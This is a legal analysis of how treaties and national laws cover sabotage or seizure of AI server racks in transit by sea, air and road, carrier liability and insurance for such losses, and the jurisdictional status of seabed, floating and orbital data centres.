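| Ship at the quay in Taiwan | Taiwan and Panama | Taiwanese police |
| Ship on the high seas | Panama | Panama, or another State with Panama's consent |
| Ship at the quay in Singapore | Singapore and Panama | Singapore police |
| Aircraft in flight | Singapore, as the State of registration, and in some cases the State below | In practice nobody until it lands, though the captain may restrain him |
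| Lorry in Germany | Germany | German police |

Canada could also apply its law at every stage because of his nationality, provided that its parliament has extended the offence to acts abroad.

Each State is sovereign over the airspace above its territory, so a cargo plane flying over India is legally in India. But the 1963 Tokyo Convention on crimes on board aircraft gives the State of registration jurisdiction and lets other States interfere with a flight only in listed cases, such as when a crime takes effect on their territory. The captain may hand the Canadian to the German police on landing if he believes the Canadian has committed a serious offence under Singapore's law.

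The sea leg is harder to police because a ship can spend days where only its flag State may make an arrest. Once the Canadian goes ashore, other States may have to act, depending on how he damaged the rack.

### Damaged cargo and the safety of the ship

In October 1985, Palestinian gunmen seized the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in the Mediterranean and killed an American passenger. The hijacking led to the 1988 Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts against the Safety of Maritime Navigation (*SUA Convention*), which now has more than 160 parties. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Violence Against Maritime Navigation And Maritime Fixed Platforms*, the American statute implementing the convention gives ships the protection that earlier treaties had given aircraft.

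Article 3 of the treaty, as printed in the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2004), lists offences that include seizing a ship by force, attacking people on board and destroying the ship. Intentionally damaging a ship's cargo is also an offence, as is placing on board a device or substance likely to damage the cargo, but in both cases only if the damage is likely to endanger the ship's safe navigation.

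Now suppose the Canadian works on the ship as an electrician. One night he opens the container and sprays salt water into the rack. The connectors corrode, and the processors are scrap by the time they reach Singapore. He has ruined $3 million of servers but has not committed an offence under the SUA Convention, because the damage was not likely to endanger the ship. If he had hidden a firebomb in the crate instead, he would have committed an offence even if the crew had put the fire out quickly, because a fire among stacked containers is very hard to fight at sea and is therefore likely to endanger the ship. The value of the cargo is irrelevant, so burning a container of old tyres can also be an international offence.

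The distinction matters most when the ship reaches port. Singapore is a party to the Convention, so if the Canadian had used the firebomb, it would have to prosecute or extradite him, much as the Terrorist Bombings Convention requires for bombers. The ship's master could also hand him over to the Singapore authorities and would have to give them any evidence the master held. The same rules would let the Netherlands try a man who set fire to a Panamanian ship in the mid-Atlantic and then docked at Rotterdam, which Dutch law might not otherwise allow. If the Canadian had used the salt water, Singapore would have no duty under the Convention and probably no criminal law that covered the act. It could hold him for Panama if Panama asked, but a flag State has little reason to pursue criminal damage to somebody else's computers.

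National laws that implement the Convention tend to copy its test. In the US, 18 U.S.C. § 2280, as published by GovInfo, punishes damage to cargo in almost the same words. vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 2291 Destruction of Vessel Or Maritime Facility* goes further, covering burning, damaging or disabling property used in loading, unloading or storing cargo, with no need to show a danger to navigation. It would clearly protect the crane that lifts the rack, and probably the container around it. It is less clear whether it protects the rack, since a rack in transit isn't being used to load or store anything.

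### Boarding with the flag State's consent

Article 9 of the 1988 Convention does not change the ordinary rules on boarding foreign ships. A 2005 protocol added a procedure for asking permission to board. The protocol came into force on 28 July 2010, according to *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, a summary by the IMO, the United Nations' shipping agency.

The procedure, in Article 8bis, applies beyond the territorial sea. The text in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005) sets out these steps:

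1. Officers of one party meet a ship that flies another party's flag, and have reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship or someone on board has committed, is committing or is about to commit a Convention offence.
2. They ask the flag State to confirm the ship's nationality.
3. If it does, they ask for permission to board, search the ship and question those on board.
4. The flag State may agree, carry out the boarding itself, join in, or refuse.

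Officers may not board a ship without the flag State's express permission, but the State can give this in advance. It may notify the IMO that other parties can board its ships if it fails to answer a request within four hours, or that they needn't wait for an answer. The four-hour rule binds only the States that choose it, so some writers' criticism that it breaches flag-State control seems unfair. None of the declarations reproduced in *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, on the Dutch government's treaty database at Overheid.nl, gives either kind of consent, though some notices sent to the IMO may not appear there.

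Even if a search finds evidence of an offence, the flag State decides whether the boarding State may detain the ship and its crew, and it keeps the right to prosecute. Officers should use force only to protect people or to overcome obstruction. The rule on compensation for an unfounded boarding is much the same as the one in the Law of the Sea Convention.

Overheid.nl lists 54 parties to the protocol, including Panama, the Marshall Islands and the United States. China, Japan, Singapore and Liberia, which has one of the world's largest shipping registers, are not parties. The crew of a US frigate who suspected a bomb in our rack could therefore use the procedure if the ship was Panamanian, but not if it was Liberian. If they suspected sabotage with salt water instead, they couldn't use it for either ship, because there would be no Convention offence to investigate.

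The protocol may be more useful for protecting cables than cargo. Its new Article 3bis makes it an offence to use a ship in a way that causes extensive destruction of an infrastructure facility and major economic loss. The protocol takes its definition of such a facility from the Terrorist Bombings Convention, so deliberately dragging an anchor across power cables could qualify. Finland, the Cook Islands and St Vincent and the Grenadines had all joined before the *Eagle S* and *Fitburg* incidents, so Finland already had a procedure for asking to board both ships. But the offence also requires a purpose of intimidating a population or compelling a government. A saboteur who hides his reasons is not compelling a government, and officers watching a tanker drag its anchor seldom have grounds to suspect either purpose.

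### Why piracy rarely fits

Piracy would be the most convenient charge because any State may punish it, but it requires a second ship. That excludes the *Achille Lauro* gunmen, who had boarded as passengers, and our electrician. Robbers who came alongside in a speedboat to steal the processors would be pirates only beyond the territorial sea. Much of the Singapore Strait lies inside the territorial seas of Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, where such an attack is armed robbery and only the coastal State's police may deal with it on the spot.

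Lawyers disagree about what "private ends" means in the definition of piracy. On the narrow view it means greed or personal hatred, so a political attack isn't piracy. A US federal appeals court took the wide view in 2013, in a case about Sea Shepherd, a group that had harassed Japanese whaling ships. It held that an attacker's ends are private unless he acts for a State, whatever his motive. Under that ruling, campaigners who rammed a ship to destroy AI chips would be pirates. A crew working for a foreign intelligence service would not be pirates on either view, so piracy law doesn't cover the most capable saboteurs.

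### Aircraft

The main treaty on sabotage of aircraft is the 1971 Montreal Convention, which nearly every State has joined. It covers destroying an aircraft in service, damaging it so that it can't fly or is unlikely to fly safely, and placing on it a device or substance likely to do either. An aircraft is in service from the start of preparations for a flight until 24 hours after landing. Unlike the SUA Convention, the Montreal Convention doesn't mention damage to cargo in its list of offences. If the Canadian soaked the rack in the freighter's hold, no aviation treaty would apply. The Montreal Convention would apply if he tampered with the rack's backup batteries so that they were likely to catch fire in flight, because the batteries would then be a device likely to destroy the aircraft.

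The 2010 Beijing Convention replaces the 1971 treaty between States that have joined both, which are still a minority. It adds the offences of using an aircraft as a weapon, attacking air navigation systems by technological means, carrying certain explosives and weapons, and organising or directing an offence. It also requires States to establish jurisdiction over offences committed by their nationals, but it adds no protection for cargo.

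The newer treaty is weaker than the 1971 treaty in one respect, because it has an exclusion for military forces like those in the 2005 protocol on ships and the Terrorist Bombings Convention. The 1971 treaty excludes attacks on military aircraft but does not exclude attacks by soldiers. It applied to the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, for which British and American prosecutors charged two Libyan intelligence agents. Libya argued that the treaty allowed it to try the men at home instead of extraditing them. The Security Council had to order their surrender, and one of them was convicted in 2001.

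### The incendiary parcels of 2024

The closest real case to a bomb in a crate of servers began in Vilnius on 19 July 2024. Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026) reports that, according to the Lithuanian investigation, a Lithuanian citizen and his accomplices sent four parcels containing homemade explosive and incendiary devices hidden in massage pillows. Two were addressed to Britain and went by DHL cargo aircraft. The courier company DPD carried the other two, which were addressed to Poland.

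The first parcel caught fire the next morning at Leipzig airport. Philipp Bauer, a security director at DHL, told the Vilnius court that the device went off at 5.43 and that the aircraft should have left at 5.30. Jauns.lv's *DHL direktors* reports that he considered the delay lucky and admitted that DHL had X-rayed the parcels without spotting the devices. DHL had recorded the position of each of the 140 parcels in the container, so investigators could tell exactly where the fire started. A second parcel burned in a lorry near Warsaw on 21 July, and a third in a Birmingham warehouse a day later. Polish investigators seized the fourth intact and learned from it how the devices worked.

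| | Vilnius | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Five men, citizens of Lithuania, Ukraine and Russia | Five people |
| Accusation | Terrorist acts and membership of a terrorist group, organised by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service | Part in the same GRU operation |
| Stage | Case sent to court in March 2026; still hearing recordings in October | On trial |
| Plea | All deny the terrorism charges | All deny the terrorism charges |

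The Vilnius defendants face up to ten years in prison. Jauns.lv's *Lietuvā tiesās piecas personas par sprādzienbīstamiem sūtījumiem uz Lielbritāniju un Poliju* reports that the indictment lists losses of €126,000 in Germany, almost €400,000 in Britain and almost €62,000 in Poland. A joint team of investigators from those three countries, Lithuania and the Netherlands linked 22 people to the operation and found that the group had sent test parcels to the United States and Canada. Five more suspects are wanted on international arrest warrants. In October the Vilnius court heard a recording of someone urging others to delete their messages, according to Diena.lt's *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla*.

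One of the five, Vasyl Kovach, a 63-year-old Ukrainian who had lived in Latvia for decades, denies that he knew what was in the packages he is accused of helping to move from Riga to Vilnius. UA.News' *Lithuania and Poland try 10 suspects in GRU sabotage cases*, citing Politico Europe, adds that members of the network received separate tasks and may not have known the whole plan. The Leyton case was similar, but the Vilnius prosecutors have charged terrorism from the start and will have to prove what each man knew or intended.

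Lithuania didn't need a treaty to try people who posted bombs in its own capital, but treaties matter for the suspects abroad, and two seem to fit. The 1971 Convention covers causing somebody to place a device on an aircraft in service if the device is likely to destroy the aircraft. The senders of the two British parcels had caused somebody to do this, since the parcels had already flown from Vilnius to Leipzig. A device that might ignite half an hour early probably was likely to destroy the aircraft, although the defence could argue that the devices were meant for warehouses. The Terrorist Bombings Convention also covers the parcels in the lorry and the warehouse, because its definition of a public transportation system includes privately owned vehicles and facilities that carry cargo for the public. However, fires that did less than €600,000 of damage altogether don't prove on their own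 the intention that it requires. The Terrorist Bombings Convention is the only one of these treaties likely to help with chips on a lorry or in a courier's depot, and then only against fire and explosives.

### Hardware altered in transit

A more careful saboteur would tamper with the hardware and leave the crate looking untouched. He might fit a coolant connector that will crack under pressure, load altered firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a machine) or solder in an extra component. The rack could then pass its checks on arrival and fail months later. Because this tampering doesn't endanger the ship or aircraft, neither the SUA Convention nor the aviation treaties apply. The Terrorist Bombings Convention doesn't apply either, unless the hardware has been packed with explosives, as the pagers that blew up in Lebanon in 2024 were. The pager attack also raises questions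 under the law of armed conflict.

The cybercrime treaties fill part of the gap. Firmware is computer data, so altering it without right is an offence under the Budapest Convention. Parties must apply that offence to acts on their territory, acts on ships that fly their flag, and some acts by their nationals abroad. Panama and Germany are parties. Panama has therefore agreed to punish someone who loads bad firmware onto a rack aboard the Panamanian ship, but it has no treaty duty to punish someone who fits a weak coolant joint in the same rack.

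In Germany, damage to a rack in transit can be easier to prosecute if it stays hidden until the rack is running than if somebody notices it on delivery. The German offence of computer sabotage protects data processing that matters to somebody, and a rack in a crate isn't processing data yet. If a rack shipped to Frankfurt fails after the operator has put it to work, the offence probably applies, and German courts have jurisdiction because the harm occurred there. If the operator finds a faulty fitting during unpacking, the prosecutor may have only a case of ordinary property damage or an attempt, committed by an unknown person at an unknown place.

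Prosecutors have to show where a shipment was tampered with, or at least that the tampering had effects in their own State. A server rack may pass through a factory, two ports, an airport and several warehouses. Numbered seals, sensors that log shocks and door openings, and a record of firmware hashes (short codes that change if the software does) can narrow the tampering down to one stage of the journey. Without such records, every State on the route can plausibly say that the crime happened somewhere else.

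Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, fitted surveillance implants and resealed the boxes. The implants were for spying, and the customers' machines kept working. But an implant that can read a server's memory may also be able to shut the server down, and until someone uses it that way, there is no damage to charge anyone with.

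### Seizure under export controls

Governments also stop chip shipments openly. The United States, Taiwan and others require licences to export the most advanced processors to certain buyers, and their customs officers may detain or seize goods that lack one. Seizure deprives the owner of the hardware just as destroying it would. In 2025 US prosecutors seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in a single smuggling investigation, and Singapore charged three men with lying to suppliers about who would ultimately use a shipment of servers.

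Seizing a shipment is lawful when an official with a legal power takes the goods in a place where his State may enforce its law, and the owner can contest the seizure in court. The United States claims that its export rules apply to a controlled chip wherever it goes. That is a claim of jurisdiction to prescribe, or make law, and it doesn't entitle American agents to open a container in Singapore without Singapore's consent, or aboard a Panamanian ship on the high seas without Panama's. Different rules apply to contraband in wartime. An officer with a valid power to detain a server rack would exceed that power if he deliberately smashed it, and in most legal systems would be guilty of criminal damage like anyone else.

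Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to see whether buyers diverted them to China. This looks a lot like tampering in transit. It is defensible if the officials had legal authority and fitted the trackers in the United States, and if the trackers only report where the servers are. A device that could also disable the servers abroad would be much harder to defend.

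### What the owner can recover

When nobody catches the saboteur, the owner turns to the carrier. The law limits what carriers pay by the weight of the goods, a method that suits coal and steel much better than processors. It counts in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund calculates from five currencies. These are the current limits for a rack of 1,500 kilograms, at a rate of $1.40 to the SDR:

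| Carriage | Limit | Most the carrier pays | Share of the $3 million price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, under the Hague-Visby Rules | 2 SDR per kg, or 666.67 SDR per package if that is higher | 3,000 SDR, or $4,200 | 0.14% |
| Sea, to or from the United States | $500 per package | $500 | 0.02% |
| Road, in Germany or between European States | 8.33 SDR per kg | 12,495 SDR, or about $17,500 | 0.6% |
| Air, under the 1999 Montreal Convention | 26 SDR per kg | 39,000 SDR, or $54,600 | 1.8% |

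Taiwan's Maritime Act uses the Hague-Visby figures, so they apply to the first leg. The 1999 Montreal Convention, which is separate from the one on sabotage, covers the flight because Singapore and Germany have both joined it. Its limit rose from 22 to 26 SDR per kilogram at the end of 2024. The limit for a direct flight from Taiwan would be less certain, because Taiwan is not a party and the owner might depend on whatever limit the airline wrote into its waybill.

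The limit also depends on how the shipment is packed and documented. The rack holds 27 removable trays. If the manufacturer shipped them in separate boxes and the bill of lading (the sea carrier's receipt) listed each one, the limit per package would apply 27 times. The total would be 18,000 SDR ($25,200), six times as much for the same equipment. The owner can also raise the limit to the equipment's full value by declaring that value before shipment and paying a higher freight charge.

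These amounts are maximums, and a sea carrier may owe nothing. US law, as the CML CMI Database summarises it, requires the carrier to take due care of the cargo and use due diligence to provide a seaworthy ship, but not to guarantee safe arrival. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit explains that carriers are immune where the damage comes from an error in navigating or managing the ship. The Hague-Visby Rules add defences for acts of war, public enemies, riots and government seizure. They also excuse the carrier for fire unless the carrier itself was at fault. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal held in a case about the tanker *Lady M* that the fire defence can cover a fire that a crew member started on purpose. If our electrician burned the rack, the owner might not get even the $4,200.

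Airlines have fewer defences than sea carriers. Under the 1999 Montreal Convention, they must pay for damage during the flight unless it results from a defect in the goods, bad packing by someone else, war or the act of a public authority at the border. These exceptions don't include sabotage by a stranger. In return, airlines' liability for cargo is capped, and the cap applies even if their own staff damaged the shipment deliberately. European road hauliers lose their cap if they or their staff cause the loss deliberately or with extreme recklessness.

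An owner's claim against a carrier usually fails if the tampering was hidden. The owner has 14 days to complain in writing to an airline about damaged cargo and one year to sue a sea carrier. If a tampered coolant joint cracks in the fourth month after delivery, the owner has missed the airline's deadline, and would still have to prove who had the rack when someone swapped the joint.

Owners therefore rely on insurance. The standard "all risks" cargo policy, the Institute Cargo Clauses (A), covers malicious damage, but its 2009 version excludes war, seizure and detention (other than by pirates), terrorism, and damage by anyone acting from a political, ideological or religious motive. So it covers a vandal's attack on the rack but not an attack by someone who wants to stop AI development, unless the owner has also bought the separate strikes clauses, which restore cover for terrorism and political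 motives. War clauses are also available, but they normally cover goods only while they are on the ship or aircraft, not in a warehouse or on a lorry. Many cargo policies also exclude harm done by means of malicious software, so an owner whose rack arrives with sabotaged firmware may be unable to recover the loss from anyone.

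## Data centres at sea and in orbit

Some companies now run servers permanently at sea, and others have put them in orbit. The legal status of a data centre at sea depends on its distance from the coast and on whether it is fixed to the seabed, rests on it or floats. The status of one in orbit depends mainly on which State registered the satellite.

### What operates and what is still a plan

China appears to run the only commercial data centres on the seabed. The newest, a set of sealed pods about 10 kilometres off Lingang in Shanghai, runs on offshore wind power and began full commercial operations in May 2026, according to *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China* (Canakci, 2026). Its stated capacity is 24 megawatts, but its current load is only 2.3 megawatts, according to Chinese state media cited in *World's first underwater data center powered by wind is now online*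 (New Atlas). China opened an earlier commercial site off Hainan in 2023 (ETV Bharat, *World's First Wind-Powered Underwater Datacentre Starts Operations In China*, 2026). Microsoft sank 855 servers off Orkney in 2018 and found that they failed less often than servers on land, but it confirmed in 2024 that it had closed the project.

Floating data centres are rarer still. One has operated for several years at Stockton, California, on a barge hull from the 1970s (MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers*). The bigger projects exist only on paper, in designs that Chernicoff (2026), in *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale*, puts at anything from 30 to 200 megawatts. Most would stay in or near a harbour:

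- Seatrium of Singapore has approval in principle for a 30-megawatt barge without engines, moored at a jetty, the trade magazine Offshore reports.
- A Japanese group led by the shipping company NYK wants to moor data centres at existing quays and leave the open sea for later, according to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026).
- Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Hitachi plan to fill retired ships with servers and keep them in port, from 2027 at the earliest (Maruccia, in *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers*).
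- Samsung Heavy Industries intends to sell a barge moored close to shore by the second quarter of 2028, according to Clubic's *Samsung Heavy Industries dévoile un data center flottant révolutionnaire*.

A few companies want to build further offshore. Mocean Energy, a Scottish firm, has designed units that would draw up to a megawatt from waves and sunlight and send their results by satellite. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* advertises barges of 75 to 100 megawatts, powered at first by gas and later by marine reactors, but shows them only in computer renderings.

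The orbital projects are smaller, and nothing now in orbit seems to come close to even the 2.3 megawatts at Lingang. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of a computing constellation. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 processor that November. Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator to approve up to a million satellites for computing.

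### Fixed, resting or floating

The Law of the Sea Convention has one set of rules for ships and another for "artificial islands, installations and structures", but it defines none of these words. A platform on steel piles is clearly a structure, and a capsule that lies on the seabed for years almost certainly is too. The Russian oil platform Prirazlomnaya stands on the bottom of the Barents Sea, held in place largely by its own weight, and the arbitrators in the *Arctic Sunrise* case readily treated it as an installation.

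A moored barge is harder to classify. States tend to treat the oil industry's floating production vessels as ships while they travel and as installations while they work at a field. On that approach, a data centre barge moored in Portugal's economic zone would come under Portuguese jurisdiction as an installation. If the barge were registered in Panama, Panama would also have jurisdiction over it as a ship. An owner might not register a barge that has no engine, but an unregistered barge under tow on the high seas could be a ship without nationality, which any State's warship may board.

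| Form | Status in the economic zone | Treaty duty to prosecute or extradite attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Structure on piles | Installation | 1988 protocol on fixed platforms |
| Capsule resting on the seabed | Almost certainly an installation | The same protocol, if the capsule counts as permanently attached |
| Moored barge | Probably an installation while moored, and also a ship if registered | Convention on attacks against ships (SUA Convention) |
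| Ship carrying servers under way | Ship | SUA Convention |

The retired ships that Mitsui and Hitachi want to use could fall outside both treaties. The SUA Convention excludes any ship "withdrawn from navigation or laid up", which seems to cover a retired car carrier moored at a quay, and the other treaty applies only to structures attached to the seabed. In practice this matters only if an attacker flees abroad, because local police can board a ship in port.

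### The coastal State's powers

All the pods at Lingang are in waters under Chinese sovereignty, so Chinese criminal law applies to them much as it does on land. Farther out, in the exclusive economic zone, the coastal State relies on its exclusive jurisdiction under Article 60 of the Law of the Sea Convention. The article covers installations for "other economic purposes", which include commercial data centres but might not include purely military ones. States also disagree about whether a foreign navy may place equipment on another State's seabed without permission.

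Article 80 applies the same rules to the continental shelf. In law, the shelf is the seabed beyond the territorial sea, out to at least 200 nautical miles and in some places much farther. If Portugal's shelf extends to 300 miles, Portugal has jurisdiction over a foreign company's data centre standing on the shelf just beyond the economic zone, although the water above is high seas. Article 87 gives every State the freedom to build installations on the high seas, subject to the rules on the shelf.

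The safety zone extends up to 500 metres from each point of the installation's outer edge, and all ships must respect it. The State must give notice of the zone's extent and can't place an installation or a zone where it would interfere with recognised sea lanes essential to international navigation.

The zone provides almost no physical protection. A cargo ship doing ten knots crosses 500 metres in just over a minute and a half, and a fast boat needs less than half a minute. The zone's value is legal. The coastal State can make unauthorised entry an offence and use the right of hot pursuit under Article 111 to chase an offender beyond the zone. The pursuit must begin while the foreign ship, or one of its boats, is in the area where the offence took place. A ship waiting a mile away also counts as present if it is working as the mother ship for its inflatables inside the zone.

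### The protocol on fixed platforms

A treaty supplementing the SUA Convention, signed on the same day in March 1988, protects offshore structures. Article 1, reproduced in UNODC's *Protocol for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, defines a fixed platform as an artificial island, installation or structure "permanently attached to the sea-bed" for exploring or exploiting resources "or for other economic purposes". The drafters had oil rigs in mind, but this definition also covers a data centre on piles.

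The protocol covers only structures "permanently" attached to the seabed, and a capsule may not qualify. According to UNODC's commentary, drilling rigs towed from site to site fall under the SUA Convention instead. If an operator lifts its capsules every few years to replace the servers, a defence lawyer could argue that they are not permanently attached. Capsules don't look much like ships, so the SUA Convention might not protect them either. The operator would have a stronger case if it bolted a permanent frame to the seabed and treated the servers as removable parts.

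The protocol covers seizing a platform by force, destroying it, damaging it in a way likely to endanger its safety, and placing on it any device or substance likely to do so. It applies whatever tools the attacker uses, so someone who cuts through a platform's legs with a torch commits an offence. The Terrorist Bombings Convention covers only attacks that use an explosive or similar device. Treaties therefore protect a data centre on a platform 50 miles off Portugal against more methods of attack than they do one in Lisbon.

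That protection covers the structure more than the computers. If the Canadian saboteur from the Lisbon example boards the platform and smashes every server rack, he has probably not committed an offence under the protocol, because the platform itself is still safe. Portugal would have to rely on its ordinary law of criminal damage. Flooding a seabed capsule would destroy the structure along with the servers, so the protocol would apply if the capsule is permanently attached to the seabed.

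Each party must apply its law to these offences when someone commits them against a platform on its continental shelf, or when one of its nationals commits them anywhere. It must also try or extradite any suspect it finds on its territory. Portugal, Canada and Mexico are all parties, so if the Canadian toppled the Portuguese platform and fled to Mexico, Mexico would have to try or extradite the suspect. China is also a party, but the main rule covers only platforms on the continental shelf, and the Lingang pods are too close to shore. Article 1(2) extends the protocol to platforms in internal waters and the territorial sea if the suspect is found in another party's territory. The protocol would therefore apply if someone attacked the Lingang pods and fled to Mexico. It would not apply if police caught the attacker in Shanghai, but China could then prosecute under its own law.

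A 2005 amendment added offences such as using explosives against a platform to intimidate a population or compel a government. *Protocol for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005) lists 35 ratifications by May 2016, none of them by China, Britain or Canada. The amendment also makes it an offence to organise or direct an attack, which would help in prosecuting someone who commissions sabotage without carrying it out, although the 1988 text already covers accomplices.

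### What Russia could and could not do to the *Arctic Sunrise*

At dawn on 18 September 2013, five inflatable boats left the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered ship that Greenpeace was using, and approached the Prirazlomnaya platform in Russia's economic zone. Two campaigners climbed the side of the platform until water cannon and the Russian coast guard forced them down. For hours afterwards, a coast guard vessel ordered the *Arctic Sunrise* to stop, but it did not. At sunset the next day, Russian officers boarded the ship by helicopter. They took it to Murmansk, arrested the 30 people on board, and charged them with piracy and later with hooliganism.

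The Netherlands took Russia to arbitration and won. The tribunal considered every ground that might have allowed Russia to act without Dutch consent (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Arbitral Tribunal Renders Award on the Merits*, 2015). Most of its findings would also apply to a data centre.

| Possible ground | The tribunal's answer | For a data centre platform |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy | No, because a platform is not a ship | The same |
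| Entry into the 500-metre zone | Yes, but only under the rules on hot pursuit, and Russia had interrupted the pursuit | The same |
| Suspected terrorism | Possible on a reasonable belief, which Russia did not have | Probably the best ground for stopping an attack before it starts |
| Laws on seabed resources | Russia could enforce them, but there was no evidence of a breach | Not available for the servers, which exploit no resources; perhaps available for wind turbines beside them |
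| Pollution | Not on these facts | Weak, unless the platform holds fuel or a reactor |
| Dangerous manoeuvring | No, because only the flag State may board or prosecute for it | The same |

The tribunal also held that protest at sea is, within limits, a lawful use of the sea connected with the freedom of navigation. A coastal State must therefore tolerate campaigners who sail around a data centre with banners. Russia did not have to let protesters climb the platform, and the tribunal did not criticise it for forcing the two climbers down, but ruled against it for seizing the ship more than a day later.

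A patrol boat that finds intruders inside the zone should therefore begin its pursuit while their boats are still there. If it leaves and comes back the next morning, it needs the flag State's permission. A State that gets this wrong may have to pay compensation. In 2017 the tribunal ordered Russia to pay about €5.4 million, and the two governments settled for half of that in 2019.

The award leaves more room for prevention, because the tribunal accepted that a coastal State may take some preventive action against a ship it reasonably believes may be involved in a terrorist attack on its installation. Portugal could rely on this to stop a boat loaded with explosives before it came within 500 metres of the installation. It would find it harder to justify stopping a man who meant to sink an unstaffed platform and hurt nobody, because States don't agree on whether attacking property alone is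 terrorism. The award binds only Russia and the Netherlands, and Russia took no part in the hearings, but the tribunal was unanimous and no other ruling deals with this question as fully.

### Beyond the continental shelf

Suppose the owner now moves the data centre to the middle of the Atlantic, beyond any State's shelf, where it floats on long mooring lines. Under Article 87, nobody may forbid this as long as the builder has due regard for other users of the sea. But Article 60 no longer applies, so the data centre loses the coastal State's jurisdiction and the ordinary safety zone. The protocol on fixed platforms doesn't apply to the deep ocean floor, so it would not cover the data centre even if the owner anchored the structure more firmly.

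The remaining protection depends on registration. If Panama has registered the data centre as a ship, Panamanian law applies on board, the SUA Convention covers attempts to sink it, and a private ship that attacks it for private ends commits piracy. If nobody has registered it, the Convention doesn't clearly give any State jurisdiction, and a prosecutor would have to rely on the attacker's nationality or perhaps the owner's. Companies such as Panthalassa, which is developing wave-powered computing nodes off the American coast, would therefore benefit from registering any nodes they send beyond the economic zone.

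An unregistered structure might have the advantage of protection under piracy law. Article 101 also treats as piracy an attack from a private ship on "persons or property in a place outside the jurisdiction of any State". Read literally, this covers a data centre under no State's jurisdiction. But the UN lawyers who drafted it in the 1950s were thinking of unclaimed islands, and the *Arctic Sunrise* tribunal had no reason to consider it, since the Prirazlomnaya was under Russian jurisdiction. No court seems to have applied it to a data centre, and an owner would be unwise to count on it.

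### Responsibility and liability in orbit

Four articles of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty matter for an orbital server. Suppose the United States has registered the server, and a satellite owned by a private company in the fictional country of Ruritania rams it.

Under *Article VI*, a State is responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continuously supervise. Ruritania is therefore responsible for the company's satellite even if no official knew about the plan. A State isn't normally responsible for what private people do on land or at sea.

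Article VII makes a launching State liable for damage that its space object causes to another State or to that State's citizens and companies. One satellite may have several launching States, because the term covers the State that launches it, the State that procures the launch, and the State whose territory or facility it is launched from.

Under Article VIII, the State of registry keeps jurisdiction over its object, which protects the attacker's satellite as much as the victim's. The United States may apply its law to what happens to its server, but it has no general right to seize the Ruritanian satellite, even if it could reach it.

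Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires States to act with due regard for each other's interests. A State that has reason to believe its planned activity could cause potentially harmful interference must consult the others before going ahead, and a State that fears interference may ask for consultations. The treaty provides no penalty for refusing to consult. It also has no equivalent of the 500-metre safety zone around installations at sea, so a satellite may lawfully drift close to an orbiting server as long as the satellite's operator shows due regard.

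Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the launching State must pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, whether or not it was at fault. Under Article III, it must pay for damage to another State's object in orbit only if the damage was due to its fault or that of people for whom it is responsible. The Convention doesn't define fault. Deliberate ramming must qualify, but the United States would have to show from tracking data that the collision was deliberate, or at least careless, while Ruritania could blame a failed thruster. When a dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided over Siberia in 2009, neither government brought a claim.

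Only a State can bring a claim under the Convention, so the owner of the server must persuade its government to act. If negotiations do not settle the claim within a year, either side can demand a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. Compensation has no ceiling, unlike a sea carrier's liability for cargo. The only well-known payment was for damage on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million in 1981 after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris across northern Canada.

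The 1972 Convention covers only damage that a space object causes. Ground-based lasers, radio jammers and malware are not space objects, so Ruritania would owe nothing under the Convention if the company used one of them to blind or shut down the server. The United States could still argue that Ruritania had broken Article VI or IX of the Outer Space Treaty, or general international law, but it would have no ready procedure for its claim.

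### Crimes against satellites

No treaty makes it a crime to damage a satellite. The aviation treaties cover aircraft, and the protocol on fixed platforms covers only structures attached to the seabed. The cybercrime treaties do cover hacking, because an orbital server is a computer system. A hacker in Germany who wipes the server commits an offence under laws that the Budapest Convention requires Germany to have. The convention may not cover jamming the server's radio link, because jamming alters no data on the server.

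The 1998 agreement on the International Space Station, which has carried small experimental servers, is the closest thing to a treaty on crime in orbit. If a crew member damages another partner State's module, the crew member's own State can normally try the case. The State whose module was damaged may try it if the crew member's State agrees or does not promise to submit the case to its prosecutors. The agreement applies only to the station and its crew.

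In the United States, section 1367 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Interference with the operation of a satellite*, punishes anyone who, without the operator's authority, intentionally or maliciously interferes with a "communications or weather satellite" or "obstructs or hinders any satellite transmission". Congress passed it in 1986, and the maximum sentence is ten years. On a strict reading, an orbital data centre is not a communications or weather satellite. The wording on transmissions is more useful, because a destroyed or jammed server can't send its results.

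The defence would point to the Department of Justice's *Interference With the Operation of a Satellite*, an archived manual for prosecutors, which describes the section as aimed at signals between the ground and the satellite. That description suggests that Congress was worried about jamming rather than deliberate collisions. It also leaves some doubt about whether the section covers the laser links that some orbital servers would use to exchange data, although "any" transmission seems broad enough to include them. The section exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies.

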